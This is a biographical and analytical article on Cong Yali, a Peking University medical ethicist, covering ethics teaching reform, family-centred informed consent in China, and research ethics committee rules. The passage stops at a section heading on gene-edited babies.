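# Cong Yali: medical ethicist and research ethics scholar at Peking University

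## Education, university posts and teaching since 1985

Cong Yali (丛亚丽) is a professor of medical ethics at Peking University Health Science Center, the university's medical campus in Beijing. Cong trained in biology and then in philosophy, joined the institution in 1995, and has written on informed consent, research on human participants, public health ethics and the duties of doctors. Cong's work matters to the ethics of medical AI in China, meaning software that learns from data and is used in diagnosis, treatment, hospital work or medical research. Such software learns from patients' records and needs testing on patients, so many of the questions it raises are older ones about consent and who may approve a study. Cong has taught those questions since the 1990s, has chaired the university's ethics committee and has directed an ethics and law centre at its health data institute.

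A research ethics committee, or institutional review board (IRB), must approve a study on people before it starts and can demand changes or stop it. Informed consent is a person's free agreement to treatment or research after learning its purpose, risks and alternatives. A human research protection programme (HRPP) is an institution's whole system for protecting research participants, including the ethics committee.

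### Degrees and posts

Cong earned a bachelor's degree in biology (1985–1989) and a master's in philosophy (1989–1992) at Beijing Normal University, then a doctorate in philosophy at Renmin University of China (1992–1995). Peking University's faculty profile, *CONG Yali*, gives these dates. The master's was in the philosophy of science and technology, according to Shenzhen University's notice of a guest lecture, *关于医师职业精神，我们医学生可以做些什么？* (2018). *Yali Cong*, a biography from Bayer, the German drug and chemicals company on whose Bioethics Council Cong has sat, lists the same subject for the doctorate. Cong later came to think that the distance between philosophers and practising doctors was one of the main problems in teaching medical ethics in China.

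In 1995 Cong worked at Beijing Medical University, which was then independent. It merged into Peking University in 2000 and became the Health Science Center, although Peking University's *History* dates the merger to 2002. The medical university had set up a teaching and research section on medical ethics in 1988. In July 2002 the Health Science Center combined its humanities, language, physical education and basic science teaching in a School of Foundational Education, and in April 2008 it added an Institute for Medical Humanities. Cong's unit has been called the School of Health Humanities since November 2018. Within the school, the medical ethics section and a health law section dating from 2003 joined to form the Department of Medical Ethics and Law. Cong was already the department's director in September 2018, when the university was still setting it up.

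Most of the profiles are undated, so it is harder to tell which of these posts Cong holds today. The evidence is strongest for the professorship. Peking University's list of doctoral supervisors, *北京大学公共教学部博士生导师名单* (2019), includes Cong as a professor of medical ethics and the only supervisor in ethics. The Harvard China Health Partnership, which held a conference with Cong in October 2023, also described Cong as a Peking University professor.

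It is less certain that Cong still chairs the department. Peking University's *Department of Medical Ethics and Law* lists Cong as its chairman, but also as chairman-elect of the Chinese Medical Association's Medical Ethics Branch. Cong chaired the branch from 2020 to 2024, so the page's text must predate that term and is weak evidence for 2026. Guangxi Medical Association's *广西医学会医学伦理学分会换届大会暨 2026 年学术年会/全区伦理审查能力提升培训班在邕顺利召开* (2026) shows that the branch has a new chair, Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University. World Economic Forum's *Cong Yali* still lists Cong as deputy director of the Institute of Medical Humanities. The institute took its present name in 2018, so the biography is probably old and the position no longer current.

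### Reforming the ethics course

Two years after arriving, Cong published a short account of the department's teaching, *The Teaching of Medical Ethics in Beijing Medical University* (1997). Medical ethics had been open to undergraduates since the 1980s, except in the school of pharmacy, but until 1992 the teachers covered only theories, principles and standards, and students showed little interest. Cong wrote that the department began reforming its teaching that year with support from the China Medical Board of New York, an American foundation that funds medical education in China.

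Students took the new course in their third year, as they started clinical studies. Half of it was still systematic, covering the history of medical ethics, the main ethical theories, the duties of doctors to patients and society, and the moral problems of particular departments such as emergency medicine and psychiatry. The other half was case discussion. In one case, a 36-year-old worker needed a kidney transplant that neither the worker nor the factory could afford. Some students wanted society to pay, and some wanted the hospital to lower its price. Others answered that a hospital is not a charity. A few offered their own money or a kidney, which moved Cong. The department also trained clinical doctors to guide students through the moral problems they met on the wards.

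A survey of 107 students seemed to support the change. The share who were uninterested in the course or reluctant to take it fell from 31% beforehand to 11% afterwards. The share who thought the subject important rose from 27% to 73%, and 16% asked for more time on it. Cong concluded that the reformed method was better than the old one. The survey does not fully support that conclusion, because it compared attitudes before and after the new course and included no group that took the old one. It also did not measure whether students reasoned better about cases.

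The course also taught the four standard principles of Western medical ethics: nonmaleficence (do no harm), beneficence (do good), justice and autonomy (respect for the patient's own decisions). Cong wrote that Western teachers put autonomy first, while in China it came last, because a doctor planning an operation would talk to the relatives instead of the patient. Cong discussed this practice at length in a 2004 paper on informed consent.

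Frank Leavitt, an ethicist at Ben Gurion University in Israel, published a reply alongside the article. He thought the third year was late to start, since students may by then have acquired a rigid "physician's" way of thinking. He also found the content surprisingly Western, with nothing on Confucianism, the Tao, Marxism or traditional Chinese medicine. Finally, he argued that involving the family should give a patient more autonomy, because a patient with relatives at hand is less isolated and less dependent on the doctor. This last objection holds only if relatives speak alongside the patient, but in the practice Cong had described, they spoke in the patient's place.

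Cong spent part of 2002 as a fellow of the MacLean Center for Clinical Medical Ethics at the University of Chicago and developed a sharper view there of what was wrong in China, starting from a death in Jiangsu Province. A 42-year-old woman with abdominal pain had come to a rural hospital one evening, and at 8.50 pm the staff ordered blood from a donor centre in Yangzhou. By 9.30 they had found that her spleen was ruptured and that she had lost at least four litres of blood. Her family asked the hospital to take their blood, but it refused because the county health bureau had just told hospitals not to collect blood themselves. The blood from Yangzhou arrived at 10.20, her heart stopped five minutes later, and she died at 11.30.

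Cong presented the case to 47 medical students in Beijing and 14 in Chicago. In Beijing, 13 thought the hospital's conduct was legal and moral, and 34 thought it was legal but immoral. Only 11 of those 34 said they would take the family's blood and risk breaking the law. Almost all the Chicago students said they would take it. The comparison is loose because the Chicago group was small and its members had no reason to fear a Chinese health bureau. It may be more telling that all 47 Beijing students called the refusal legal, although the national law that Cong quoted let hospitals collect blood in an emergency if they made sure it was safe.

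In *Consideration of medical ethics education in China*, a 2003 chapter, Cong argued that Chinese medical students picked up a habit of self-protection from the doctors who trained them. Disputes and lawsuits had made those doctors wary, and students who identified with them adopted the habit before qualifying. Cong did not conclude that the students cared less about patients. Ethics teachers were poorly placed to counter this habit. Most taught full time, about three fifths had a background in philosophy, education, psychology or other humanities, and those with a medical background usually did not practise. The course lasted only 20 to 40 hours. In Chicago, doctors, nurses and students could attend a case conference every Wednesday, whereas Chinese hospitals had only begun to form ethics committees and seldom included an ethicist on them.

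The Chinese-language version of the comparison, *北京大學和芝加哥大學醫學倫理學教育和實踐機制比較研究*, is more critical of the teachers. In 1997 case discussion had been the proposed remedy. Five years later, Cong observed that case teaching was now common but hard to deepen, and that students often left feeling they had learned nothing. Cong attributed this to teachers not knowing how to lead students through the cases, rather than to ethical cases having no fixed answers. Cong's proposals lay mostly outside the classroom: ethics training for the doctors who supervise students, joint research by ethicists and doctors, working ethics committees, and regular discussion of cases from the hospital's wards.

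Cong wrote about undergraduate teaching again in 2010, for the newsletter of the International Association of Bioethics. Cong also co-wrote *Medical ethics education in China* (2017), a survey of students and teachers at three medical schools. The schools differed enough in topics, methods, assessment and staffing that the study placed them at different levels of development, and all of them still had much to improve. The study also found that society outside the medical school can do much to shape students' professional values, which fits Cong's earlier argument about what students pick up on the wards.

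Cong has taught medical ethics, bioethics, public health ethics and research integrity at Peking University, and by September 2018 had supervised more than 15 master's students and four doctoral students. *Course Specification*, an undated syllabus from the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, describes a 16-hour course under Cong's name, in Chinese and English. The doctor–patient relationship, informed consent, confidentiality and truth-telling, and research ethics get two hours each, and the consent classes include principles for family consent on a patient's behalf. A final presentation counts for half the mark. All 16 hours are listed as lectures, with none for tutorials or discussion, so on paper the format is closer to the old Beijing course than to the reformed one. Leavitt's complaint would still apply in part, because four of the five set books are by Western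 authors, although the syllabus does cover Chinese hospice care and health reform.

### Medical professionalism and the doctor–patient relationship

From 2008, a good part of Cong's work concerned medical professionalism, meaning the duties and standards that doctors owe to patients and society as members of a profession. Reforming a course can do only so much if students learn their ethics from doctors. On 30 June 2008 the Health Science Center approved a China–US centre for medical professionalism, in partnership with the Institute on Medicine as a Profession in the United States. Ke Yang, a former head of the Health Science Center, became director, and Cong became a vice-director and ran the centre's work, according to Peking University's *北京大学医学部中美医师职业精神研究中心*. The centre later held 11 annual symposia and funded 14 research projects with more than 1.4 million yuan. It says it brought professionalism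 into the mainstream of Chinese medical ethics, but gives no measure of this.

Cong also held visiting posts at Duke University (2010) and Utrecht University (2015), and led a study of how Chinese cancer patients and their families make decisions. In *Doctor-Patient-Relationship*, a talk given in Hong Kong, Cong (2016) reported 33 interviews in Beijing hospitals with 11 doctors, one patient of each doctor, and one relative of each patient. (A Chinese slide in the same talk lists 15 such groups.) All the patients knew they had cancer, but most had learned it in stages and knew less than their doctor and relatives did. Families passed on the information that supported the treatment they preferred, and they underestimated how well the patient could cope with the diagnosis.

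Doctors mostly went along with this. They feared a public quarrel, violence or a complaint that would count in their evaluation, and they preferred the family to take responsibility for the choice. They also worried about lawsuits, although Cong noted that these were fairly uncommon and that families usually lost. Doctors were more likely to turn directly to the patient when the family seemed unable to decide because of age or poor literacy. Patients therefore gained a say when the family was weak, which fits poorly with Leavitt's hope that family involvement strengthens the patient. The sample is limited evidence because, as Cong noted, families who travel to Beijing for treatment are unusually determined and the doctors chose whom the interviewers met.

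Cong then compared the findings with medicine under the Qing dynasty, drawing on Chinese historians. Families in that period chose the doctor, often called in several who disagreed, and made the final decision. Doctors protected themselves by avoiding dangerous cases, sometimes pretending to be ill. If a patient died, a magistrate typically tried to calm the dispute by making the doctor return the fee. Hospitals, courts, medical schools and insurance have since changed the setting, but in Cong's view the family still dominates and the patient's right to decide is still weak. Cong proposed a real professional body for medicine, legal protection for the rights of both doctors and patients, and education in professionalism from medical school onward. An article the following year, Cong (2017), in *医患关系再思考*, built on the same interviews. In it, Cong distinguished getting rid of a disease from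 treating a patient responsibly, and argued that the two imply different ideas of what a doctor is for.

As part of the same effort, Cong was chief editor of the *Chinese Medical Humanities Review* (2014), which the centre used for a special issue on professionalism. Cong was also chief editor of two Bluebooks (periodic Chinese reports on the state of a field) on the doctor–patient relationship. Peking University Medical Press published the 2013–2014 volume in 2015 and the 2015–2016 volume in 2017.

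In September 2018 Cong lectured at Shenzhen University on what medical students can do about professionalism. At the conference with the Harvard China Health Partnership, held in Beijing on 21 and 22 October 2023, more than ninety health experts, policymakers and physicians discussed eight topics in medical ethics and professionalism. The organisers planned a book of eight cases on professional ethics in China, which Peking University Press was to publish in 2024.

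## Critical care, the family and informed consent, 1998 to 2011

In the 1997 account of the Beijing course, students argued over who should pay for a worker's kidney transplant. Cong wrote about the cost of care across the whole health system in *Ethical Challenges in Critical Care Medicine*, published in the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy* in 1998. In 2004 Cong published a longer article in the same journal about relatives who speak in the patient's place, a problem that had also come up in the course.

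### Paying for intensive care

Cong's abstract for the 1998 article lists five problems. Intensive care was expensive, and how people paid for it affected who could get it. Much more money was spent on patients who died than on those who survived. Doctors had to judge how far to go to save a patient, and provision varied greatly by region. Cong linked these problems to China's culture, public policy and health care system, and concluded that China should put more resources into ordinary medical services rather than critical care.

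The comparison between patients who died and patients who lived supports this conclusion less than it seems to. Intensive care units admit people who are likely to die, and doctors often cannot tell in advance which of them will, so high spending on those who died was not necessarily waste. The points about access are more persuasive, because a unit that most people cannot afford or reach does little for them. Cong's next publication on the health system, a 1999 chapter, was about community medical services.

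Cong and Linying Hu returned to unequal access in "The VIP Floors", a two-page case study for the *Hastings Center Report*, an American bioethics journal. Peking University lists the case study under 2005. Premium services later spread through Chinese public hospitals. Beijing Review reported in 2014 that one Guangzhou hospital charged 3,000 yuan ($484) a day for a "five-star" delivery room and a choice of obstetrician, and that such services made it harder for ordinary people to see experienced doctors.

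In the cancer interviews that Cong presented in 2016, the financial burden on the family sometimes influenced which treatment the relatives chose.

### The doctor–family–patient relationship

Cong's main work on consent is *Doctor-family-patient relationship: The Chinese paradigm of informed consent* (2004), which draws on in-depth interviews with eighteen physicians, patients and family members. In the abstract, Cong wrote that bioethics was remote from Chinese people, including many medical students and professionals, and that the important relationship in Chinese hospitals had three parties instead of two. Cong thought this model reflected Confucian commitments and traced its roots through the history of Chinese culture and the medical profession. Cong predicted that the model would develop further in China but keep its Chinese character.

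The abstract therefore contains a description, an explanation and a forecast, but no claim that relatives ought to decide. A practice can be deeply rooted and likely to last, yet still be bad for patients. The subtitle is more ambiguous because the phrase "paradigm of informed consent" treats family consent as one form of consent. On the usual definition, a competent patient (one able to understand and decide) has not consented if only the relatives have agreed.

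Three questions need separating here: whom the doctor tells, who decides and who signs.

*Obligation informed consent and health care reforms in China* cites Cong's article for the view that doctors must tell patients about the illness, the planned tests, the dangers of different treatments, the doctor's recommendation and the follow-up. In practice, doctors give much of this information to the relatives. According to *Family roles in informed consent from the perspective of young Chinese doctors*, Chinese doctors customarily inform both the patient and the family, and in some cases they tell the family first and leave the relatives to talk to the patient.

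*The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice in Two Megacities* (Li, Walker and Nie, 2025) brings together studies of who signs consent forms. In these studies, relatives signed 49% to 70% of the forms and patients 23% to 30%, while both signed 8.4%. These figures may understate the family's control, because some doctors let the relatives decide and then ask the patient to sign.

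Eighteen interviews can show how such a model works, and the signature figures give some idea of how common it is, but those figures do not show that Confucian commitments are the cause. Fear of the relatives gives doctors a more immediate reason to go to them first. Sixth Tone's *The Backstory of China’s Real-Life ‘Farewells’*, an anthropological account of a tumour hospital, describes a training session in which a senior doctor advised new staff to get the family's permission before telling a patient anything. The doctor cited a colleague whom a family had taken to court after a patient learned about his condition and jumped to his death.

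Cong's later interviews also suggest that doctors defer to families to protect themselves. Cong found that wary doctors might not intervene even when the family's decision went against the patient's interests. The two explanations are compatible, since Confucian values may lead families to feel entitled to decide, while doctors may give way for defensive reasons. But if doctors consult relatives mainly to protect themselves, better legal protection could change the practice, and respect for Chinese culture is a weak reason to preserve it.

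### How a cancer diagnosis reaches the patient

In 2018, Li and colleagues interviewed 13 patients, 14 family caregivers and 9 health professionals in Tianjin and Beijing. Their account describes what typically happens after a scan shows cancer in a patient who is fully able to make decisions.

The doctor approaches the family first and tells the patient nothing until the family's wishes are clear. One doctor in the study asked patients to sit where they could not hear the conversation. One relative usually speaks for the family, though sometimes two or three do, and the family decides how much to tell the patient. If the patient then asks the doctor directly, the doctor refers the question to the relatives or changes the subject. A patient who insists may get some minor details.

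Relatives tend to disclose more when the patient has nearly guessed the truth or when knowing it would make the patient cooperate with treatment. Doctors resist a request for secrecy mainly when patients who don't know their diagnosis endanger themselves by refusing treatment. If the patient and family disagree about treatment, most doctors leave them to sort it out.

Some patients are content with this. A few told the interviewers that they would rather not hear about their condition unless it affected their recovery. One relative had withheld a figure for three-year mortality, believing it could only cause distress. The family's control over the choice of treatment is harder to defend, because relatives may not want what the patient wants. In the interviews that Cong reported in 2016, patients and relatives differed over quality of life and over how to weigh competing values. Relatives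 who filter the information can settle such a disagreement without the patient knowing about it.

Li and colleagues found that the practice can harm patients by delaying treatment, making them feel abandoned, and leaving them unable to manage their own illness, although its main defence is that it spares them harm. Participants' answers also depended on whose place they imagined themselves in: as caregivers, most thought the family approach better for the patient, but as patients, most wanted to know and to have a chance to decide. The sample was small, however, and only three of the 13 patients had themselves had information withheld at first. The quantitative studies that the researchers cite link non-disclosure to shorter survival and find no reduction in anxiety or depression. The survival result may be misleading, since families may hide more from the sickest patients.

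Secrecy can also hurt the people who keep it. Slides for *Bioethics Journal Club Truth telling* (2017), a discussion at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, mention relatives who withdraw emotionally under the burden and nurses who feel "moral distress" when a doctor withholds the truth.

### Is concealment a Chinese tradition?

Ruiping Fan and Benfu Li (2004) defended concealment in *Truth telling in medicine*, the article printed directly after Cong's. They wrote that Chinese medical ethics remained committed to hiding the truth, and to lying when necessary, to achieve the family's view of the patient's best interests. They set out to describe the family-centred Confucian commitments that would justify a doctor's deception. Their thesis is much stronger than anything in Cong's abstract. Fan had already written about the opposite view in *Truth Telling to the Patient* (2000), which starts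 from the American physician Edmund Pellegrino's claim that truth-telling is a general moral requirement and not just a product of culture.

Kong Xiangjin and Zhao Mingjie of Dalian Medical University gave the defenders some evidence in *基於儒家家庭本位思想的知情同意原則的思考* (2013), which reported a 2010 survey of 4,000 inpatients in ten Chinese cities. About 85% thought hospitals needed to practise informed consent. Asked who should sign the form when the patient is conscious, 52.8% chose a relative and 39.5% the patient. Kong and Zhao concluded that informed consent could work in China only if the family took the leading role. But the question was about signing, and patients who are happy for a son or daughter to handle the form may still want to know what is wrong with them.

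Jing-Bao Nie, a bioethicist at the University of Otago in New Zealand who trained in medicine in China, has been the most persistent critic. Nie (2011), in *The “Cultural Differences” Argument and Its Misconceptions*, separates two claims in the case for concealment. The descriptive claim is that concealment is the authentic Chinese norm, and the normative claim is that doctors should therefore follow it. Nie rejects both, but points out that people can accept the first and reject the second. Cong's abstract contains only something like the first claim.

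Nie's historical evidence comes largely from biographies of celebrated physicians spanning some twenty-six centuries, in which doctors tell patients directly that they are dying. In the West, doctors normally concealed such prognoses until the 1960s and 1970s. In *The Fallacy and Danger of Dichotomizing Cultural Differences*, Nie (2012) notes that the American Medical Association's 1847 code endorsed concealment, and suggests that the modern Chinese habit may come partly from the older Western one. By the 1980s, concealment was firmly established in China. As a medical student and intern, Nie learned to write the English abbreviation "Ca" on a patient's card instead of the Chinese character for cancer.

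A reviewer of Nie's book on Chinese medical ethics argued in BMJ's *Book Review* (2012) that Nie sometimes confuses behaviour with values. Famous doctors may have told patients the truth without holding anything like the modern principle of truth-telling. This is a fair objection to relying on the biographies, but it applies equally to the defenders, who infer a Chinese value from what Chinese doctors do today. In the historical material that Cong presented in 2016, doctors and relatives under the Qing dynasty acted together even when the patient had his own view. Both accounts could be right, because Nie's evidence is about who heard the truth and Cong's is about who made the decision.

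Nie's surveys are more useful for present-day practice. Three of them asked patients and relatives the same question:

| Survey, as reported by Nie | Patients in favour | Relatives in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Shenyang: telling patients about a terminal illness (198 patients, 312 relatives) | 94% | 82.7% |
| Beijing: telling the patient about cancer, alone or with relatives (175 patients, 238 relatives) | 73.4% | 18.5% |
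| Chengdu: telling patients about early-stage cancer (382 patients, 482 relatives) | 90.8% | 69.9% |
| Chengdu: telling patients about terminal-stage cancer (same sample) | 60.5% | 34.4% |

Nie concedes that some of the mainland surveys had flaws in sampling and design. Surveys of cancer patients also probably miss many people whose families have hidden the diagnosis from them. Still, in all three cities patients favoured disclosure more than relatives did, which suggests that the family's view is an unreliable guide to the patient's. A sizeable minority in the surveys did not want to be told, especially about terminal illness. Nie argues that doctors should not force the truth on them, and might ask patients before the diagnosis how much they want to know.

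Nie defends the normative claim from within Confucianism. Truthfulness is one of its cardinal virtues, but not an absolute one, since Confucius approved of a father and son who concealed each other's misconduct. Nie would therefore allow concealment in rare cases, such as a confirmed risk of suicide, and would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to conceal. Nie also appeals to the Confucian rule against imposing on others what one does not want for oneself. In a survey of 180 nurses in Shandong, 92.6% would want to know about their own severe or terminal illness, but 71.6% would withhold such news from a patient. Younger doctors show signs of change. When Nie asked a class of 50 at Cong's institution in 2009 whether they would tell patients, the great majority raised their hands.

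Other Chinese writers have looked for a position between Nie's and Fan's. Yang Tongwei and Feng Zhanqi, in *知情同意的權利主體* (2008), found support in Confucian ethics for both individual wishes and family care. They proposed that when a patient is competent, relatives should take part in the discussion but only the patient's own consent should be valid. Cheng (2017), in *當代中國家庭醫療決策的倫理策略*, accepted that Confucian ethics supports the family's authority over medical decisions, but thought it problematic when relatives hide information, sometimes with the doctor's cooperation. Zhu (2009), in *中國文化是否構成了對知情同意的挑戰？*, held that the existence of family consent does not justify it, and judged the practice by whether it protected the patient's interests and rights.

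That is a better test than cultural authenticity, and family consent only partly meets it. Many patients want relatives involved and are willing to let them sign for them. There is much less evidence that patients want relatives to keep the diagnosis from them, or that they benefit from this.

### Article 1219 of the Civil Code

Under Article 1219 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, medical staff must explain the patient's condition and treatment to the patient. Before surgery or a special examination or treatment, they must also explain the risks and alternatives and obtain the patient's explicit consent. If telling the patient is impossible or inappropriate, they must explain these matters to close relatives and obtain their consent instead. *Practical dilemmas and communication reconstruction of patients' right to informed consent* traces a gradual shift in Chinese legislation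 from relatives as the main authority, to shared decisions, to a framework centred on the patient.

The scope of the exception depends on the word "inappropriate", which clearly covers unconscious patients. *Improving Chinese patients’ autonomy in medical decision-making through policy frameworks* extends the exception to psychologically fragile patients and treats the reliance on close relatives as an expression of familism. If a doctor accepts the relatives' word that a patient is too fragile to know, the exception could cover many cancer diagnoses. The families in Cong's interviews underestimated how well patients could cope, which is a reason for doctors to make their own assessment.

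Under Article 1219, relatives stand in for a patient whom staff cannot or should not inform, but the article does not require their agreement when the patient is competent and informed. *Translation of bioethics across cultural borders*, a study of palliative care, gives relatives a larger role than this when it cites the article as an example of the law requiring the family's involvement. Hospitals often go further than the law. Li and colleagues found that many require patients to have a healthcare proxy, a person who can decide on their behalf.

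Defenders of the family model have criticised the law itself. In a 2015 article discussed in *Obligation informed consent and health care reforms in China*, Fan and Mingxu Wang argued that importing informed consent had confused patients, families and physicians about the harm that individual decisions can do.

Practice has changed more slowly than the law. Families still commonly have the final say when a patient is terminally or critically ill, even if the patient is fully competent, according to Li, Walker and Nie (2026). Cong's 2004 forecast was right in that respect, although it was vague enough to fit several outcomes. For example, a model that "developed further" might give patients more information while leaving the family in charge, and some professional guidance has moved in that direction. In 2008 thirteen hospitals and the journal *Medicine and Philosophy* issued principles on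 telling cancer patients the truth. As Nie describes them, the principles recommended only partial disclosure but shifted the debate from whether to tell patients to when and how.

### From explanation to criticism

Cong wrote about consent again in 2011, in a chapter for *The SAGE Handbook of Health Care Ethics* with Vilhjálmur Árnason, an Icelandic philosopher, and Hongwen Li. The chapter's title, "Informed Consent", does not mention a Chinese paradigm. This is weak evidence that Cong's view had changed, since a handbook calls for a general title and the chapter had three authors.

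The 2016 talk is a better guide to Cong's later views. In 2004 Cong had explained the family's role and expected it to last, but by 2016 Cong was openly critical of its effects on patients. Cong listed possible harms of family involvement: doctors protecting themselves, strained family relations, and patients who felt they were a burden. Cong also called for a broad change in attitudes towards equality and described the need for "enlightenment" as urgent, while accepting that the culture could not change quickly and that some of it might be worth keeping.

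## Research ethics committees and professional bodies since 2006

A research ethics committee can block a study even when the patient and the whole family are willing. Such committees were still new in Chinese hospitals when Cong returned from Chicago. Strengthening them became one of Cong's main interests, and the Wellcome Genome Campus' *你的DNA,你的话语权* (2019) lists it as a focus of Cong's research.

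### From drug trials to all medical research

Clinical pharmacologists, including Li Jiatai and Sang Guowei, introduced the idea of ethics review to China in the 1980s, according to *Chinese Ethics Review System* (2016). Xiangya Hospital set up a committee in 1994 and Peking Union Medical College Hospital in 1996. In March 1997 the health minister, Chen Minzhang, ordered medical research institutions to set up committees. Early rules concentrated on drug trials and left gaps elsewhere. For example, the 1998 rules on human genetic resources required consent from donors and relatives for international collaborations but did not mention committee review, according to *Following the giant's paces*.

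By 2006 every hospital running clinical trials had to have a review board. That August, during the World Congress of Bioethics in Beijing, a health ministry official announced broader rules, due to take effect on 1 January 2007. The rules would require health departments across the country to set up committees to monitor research in their areas. Cong, who advised the science news site SciDev.Net on research ethics, told the site's Hepeng Jia that the rules should improve practice. But the authorities, Cong added, would have to work hard to implement them and to make regional officials better at reviewing studies.

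In the same year Cong was corresponding author of "Human Subjects Protections in Clinical Trials in China: A Focus on the Institute Level", in the *International Journal of Pharmaceutical Medicine*. One co-author was Benfu Li, who with Fan had defended concealing diagnoses two years earlier. The focus on institutions was sensible, because a ministry can more easily order a hospital to have a committee than supply members who can recognise a bad study and are willing to turn down a senior colleague.

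In November 2010 the drug regulator issued guidelines on how ethics committees for clinical trials should work. The guidelines called for members from different disciplines, equal numbers of men and women, and someone unconnected with the institution running the trial, as Beijing Review (2010) reported. Rules from 2016 covered biomedical research more generally, but applied only to medical and health institutions.

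Four government bodies went further in February 2023 when they issued the National Health Commission's *Measures for Ethical Review of Life Science and Medical Research* (2023). The measures cover universities and research institutes as well as hospitals, and they count work on people's health records or behaviour as research on people. Ethics bodies had been uncommon outside hospitals. *Ethics rules to safeguard human trials* (Wang, 2023) cites a survey published in 2020 that found them in 87.5% of medical institutions, 17.6% of universities, 5.4% of research institutions and 1% of companies.

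An institution without a suitable committee can now ask another institution's committee, or a regional one, to review a study. A hospital may not use the committee of a lower-grade hospital. Zhai Xiaomei, a bioethicist at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, told Wang that some institutions run only two or three such projects a year and others cannot find qualified experts. The arrangement partly solves the problem that Cong raised in 2006, because it gives more institutions access to scarce expertise, but the reviewers may know little about the place where the study happens.

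### How a committee handles a study

Under the 2023 Measures, a committee has at least seven members, including both men and women. They are drawn from experts in fields such as life science, medicine, bioethics and law, and from members of the public outside the institution. Members serve for up to five years at a time and choose a chair, whom the institution then appoints.

The researcher sends the committee the study plan, the consent form, any recruitment advertisements, a declaration of conflicts of interest and proof of where samples or data came from. Under Peking University's trial guide for applicants from December 2013, the office of the committee that Cong later chaired had five working days to check that the file was complete. A full review cost 5,000 yuan for a company-funded study, 2,000 yuan for one funded by a government, foundation or international organisation, and 400 yuan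 for an internal project.

Some studies need little or no review. Under the Measures, research on public or anonymised data may be exempt if it harms nobody and involves no sensitive personal information or commercial interest. At Peking University, the committee decided on exemptions because researchers have an obvious interest in being exempted. Two or more members can review a study that poses no more than minimal risk, or small changes to an approved study. If they disagree, the whole committee meets to review it. Peking University's committee normally met once a month, on a Thursday afternoon.

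At the meeting, members consider whether the study has scientific and social value and whether its risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. They check that the researchers will choose participants fairly and that the consent form is complete and easy to understand. Anyone with a conflict of interest must stay out of the review. Approval requires votes from more than half of all members, not just of those present, and the committee records any dissent. It can also reject the study or ask for changes, and must give its reasons. It must decide within 30 days of accepting the application, or generally within 72 hours in an emergency such as an epidemic.

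Before the study starts, the researcher, the committee and the institution enter its details in a national registration system. The committee then reviews it at least every 12 months and can suspend or end it. Researchers need new approval to change the study plan or consent form. They must report serious adverse events immediately, whereas Peking University's 2013 guide gave them seven working days. Under that guide, researchers could depart from the approved plan without prior approval only if participants were in immediate danger.

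Under the Measures, relatives have a smaller role in consent than they do in ordinary treatment. Participants must sign for themselves, or give recorded oral consent if they cannot write. A guardian signs for someone who lacks full legal capacity, but the researcher must still explain the study in terms that person can follow and ask for their agreement. The Measures have no equivalent of the Civil Code's exception for patients whom it is "inappropriate" to tell. The researcher must explain the purpose of the study and the alternative treatments, so a competent patient whose family has hidden a cancer diagnosis from them cannot properly join a cancer trial.

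Independence is harder to secure. The Measures forbid anyone to interfere in a committee's decisions, but the committee depends on its institution for money and staff, and the institution can replace members as it sees fit. An institution needs some power of this kind to deal with a committee that does poor work, but a hospital could also use it to remove reviewers who held up a profitable trial. Government inspectors are supposed to check that a committee has the resources to work independently, but those resources would not protect a member the hospital wanted to replace.

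Committees may also need different expertise as research changes. In *New requirements and key points for review for research related to health information data*, Chen Lu and colleagues (2024) recommend adding information security specialists. Ji (2024), commenting on Kathryn MacKay's article about public health ethics, argues that review based on traditional bioethical principles needs adjusting, and that sociologists, philosophers and policymakers should help govern research alongside scientists.

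### Peking University's committee

Cong was chairing Peking University's biomedical ethics committee by September 2018, according to Shenzhen University's lecture notice. The university's faculty profile lists the post without dates.

The committee belongs to a human research protection programme that the university founded on 18 October 2010. According to Peking University training slides by Zhang Haihong of the programme's office, the programme at first concentrated on building up the committee, then began training researchers at the end of 2012. From 1 May 2014 the committee accepted applications only if the lead researcher had a training certificate. In March 2016 the programme increased its training sessions from two a year to one a month.

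In May 2016 it also started routine inspections of ongoing studies. Staff select studies for reasons such as high risk, an inexperienced or overcommitted researcher, a lack of outside monitoring or an expired approval. A quality assurance office then inspects the study, and the researcher can respond to the findings before they go to the ethics committee. These inspections may be the most useful of the changes, because ordinary follow-up relies on what researchers report about themselves. How much Cong contributed to these reforms is unclear, since Cong may not yet have been chair when they began.

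The programme had American help early on. NIH's *Enhancing capacity in human subject protections for Chinese research studies* describes a grant of $54,200 to Duke University, from September 2010 to June 2012, to develop a new ethics committee at Peking University's Clinical Research Institute. The committee was meant to be a model for others in the university and its affiliated hospitals. Cong visited Duke in 2010, but that visit alone does not show that Cong worked on the project or later chaired the same committee.

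The Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP), an American body, later accredited Peking University, as Applied Clinical Trials reported. This was probably in June 2015, the date that AAHRPP's list, *Find an Accredited Organization*, gives for five other institutions in the same group. Peking University was no longer on the list in November 2025. The reason is uncertain, because AAHRPP omits both organisations that have lost their accreditation and those whose reaccreditation is pending.

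### Research across borders

International studies also raise the question of which institution's committee should review them. Peking University's medical campus and the University of Michigan's health system fund research through the UMHS-PUHSC Joint Institute, whose *Review of Joint Institute Protocols* (2020) requires researchers to apply at both universities. Each application must describe in detail what will happen to participants in both countries. This takes more work than a single review, but it allows both committees to judge the whole study.

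Cong co-wrote *From global bioethics to ethical governance of biomedical research collaborations* (2013) with ten others. Research between continents had led to efforts to standardise law and ethics, called "global bioethics", which critics saw as an imposition on poor or non-Western countries. The paper instead proposes an approach based on how countries govern research.

The 2013 paper's lead author, Ayo Wahlberg, had managed the preparation of *Recommendations on best practice in the ethical governance* (2010) for BIONET, a Chinese and European project on research ethics. BIONET's final report, *Ethical Governance of Biological and Biomedical Research* (2010), divides the subject into deliberation, regulation, oversight and interaction with local people. Under oversight, it covers building the capacity to review studies, which was also Cong's concern in 2006. The 2013 paper is weak evidence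 of Cong's own opinions because it has many authors. Still, it approaches cultural difference differently from the 2004 article in which Cong asked what was distinctively Chinese about consent, a question two countries need not settle to agree on who should review a study and how.

Cong and Zhang Haihong also wrote "Bioethics Development in China", a chapter in the *Handbook of Global Bioethics* (2014). Cong had already written about the field in a 2003 chapter, "Bioethics in China", and in a 2008 article with Hongwen Li. The Brocher Foundation's *Beyond IRB* describes a 2023 project in which Zhang set out to find gaps in China's rules, bring values such as solidarity and transparency into ethics review, and propose a system of ethical governance for whole institutions.

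### The gene-edited babies

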